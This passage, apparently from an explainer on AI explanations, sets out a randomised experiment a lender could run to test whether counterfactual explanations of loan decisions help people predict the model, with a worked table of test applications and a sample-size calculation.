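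The alien game also can't show whether people make the mistake that Tešić and Hahn found, in which people took counterfactuals about a salary prediction as advice on how to earn more. The model in the game determines how fast the pack grows, so whatever is true of the model is true of the aliens' world. House price predictions could be used to test for this mistake, because an AI system can give weight to a feature that doesn't affect what buyers pay, but Röber and colleagues did not ask about this.

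### A test the lender could run

The lender could recruit people who don't know its formula and divide them at random into three groups. Everyone would see the same ten applications, some approved and some refused, with the decision on each. The control group would get no explanation. For each refusal, the second group would read that the score was too low, and the third would read a counterfactual.

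All three groups would then predict the lender's decisions on 20 new applications, without explanations or feedback. The main outcome would be the share of correct predictions, compared mainly between the counterfactual and control groups. If the counterfactual group also beat the placebic group, its advantage would be due to the content of the explanations.

The choice of new applications matters a great deal. Suppose a participant has learned only that an income of £42,000 is enough.

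| New application (income, debt, years) | Score | Lender's decision | Participant's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (44, 8, 4) | 44 | Approve | Approve |
| (30, 5, 5) | 35 | Refuse | Refuse |
| (45, 20, 4) | 33 | Refuse | Approve |
| (32, 10, 10) | 42 | Approve | Refuse |

This participant would get every answer right if all the applications were like the first two, but half right on the full set, which is no better than guessing. The lender should therefore include many cases where debt or years in the job change the decision.

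A counterfactual also gives readers an extra example. "With an income of £42,000, you would have got the loan" contains the same information about the model as Ben's approved application. A fourth group could see that information presented as another applicant's record. If this group predicted as well as the group that saw counterfactuals, the benefit would come from the extra example, not the counterfactual form.

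The lender should measure other outcomes separately:

- **Decisions.** Participants could say when a loan officer should overrule the model, using records of who repaid. Some of the model's decisions must be wrong, or people could score well by always agreeing with it.
- **Beliefs about the world.** Participants could say whether staying longer in a job makes someone more likely to repay, with "the explanation doesn't say" as one of the answers. That is the correct answer for anyone who has seen only a counterfactual about the model.
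- **Satisfaction.** Participants could rate the explanations and their own understanding before and after the predictions.

To work out how many people it needs, the lender can use a standard formula for comparing two averages,

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the lender wants to detect an improvement of 10 points, d is 0.5 and each group needs 63 people. Detecting an improvement of 5 points would take 251. The lender should also allow for exclusions. If it lost 26% of its participants, as Kuhl and colleagues did, it would have to recruit 86 people per group to finish with 63.
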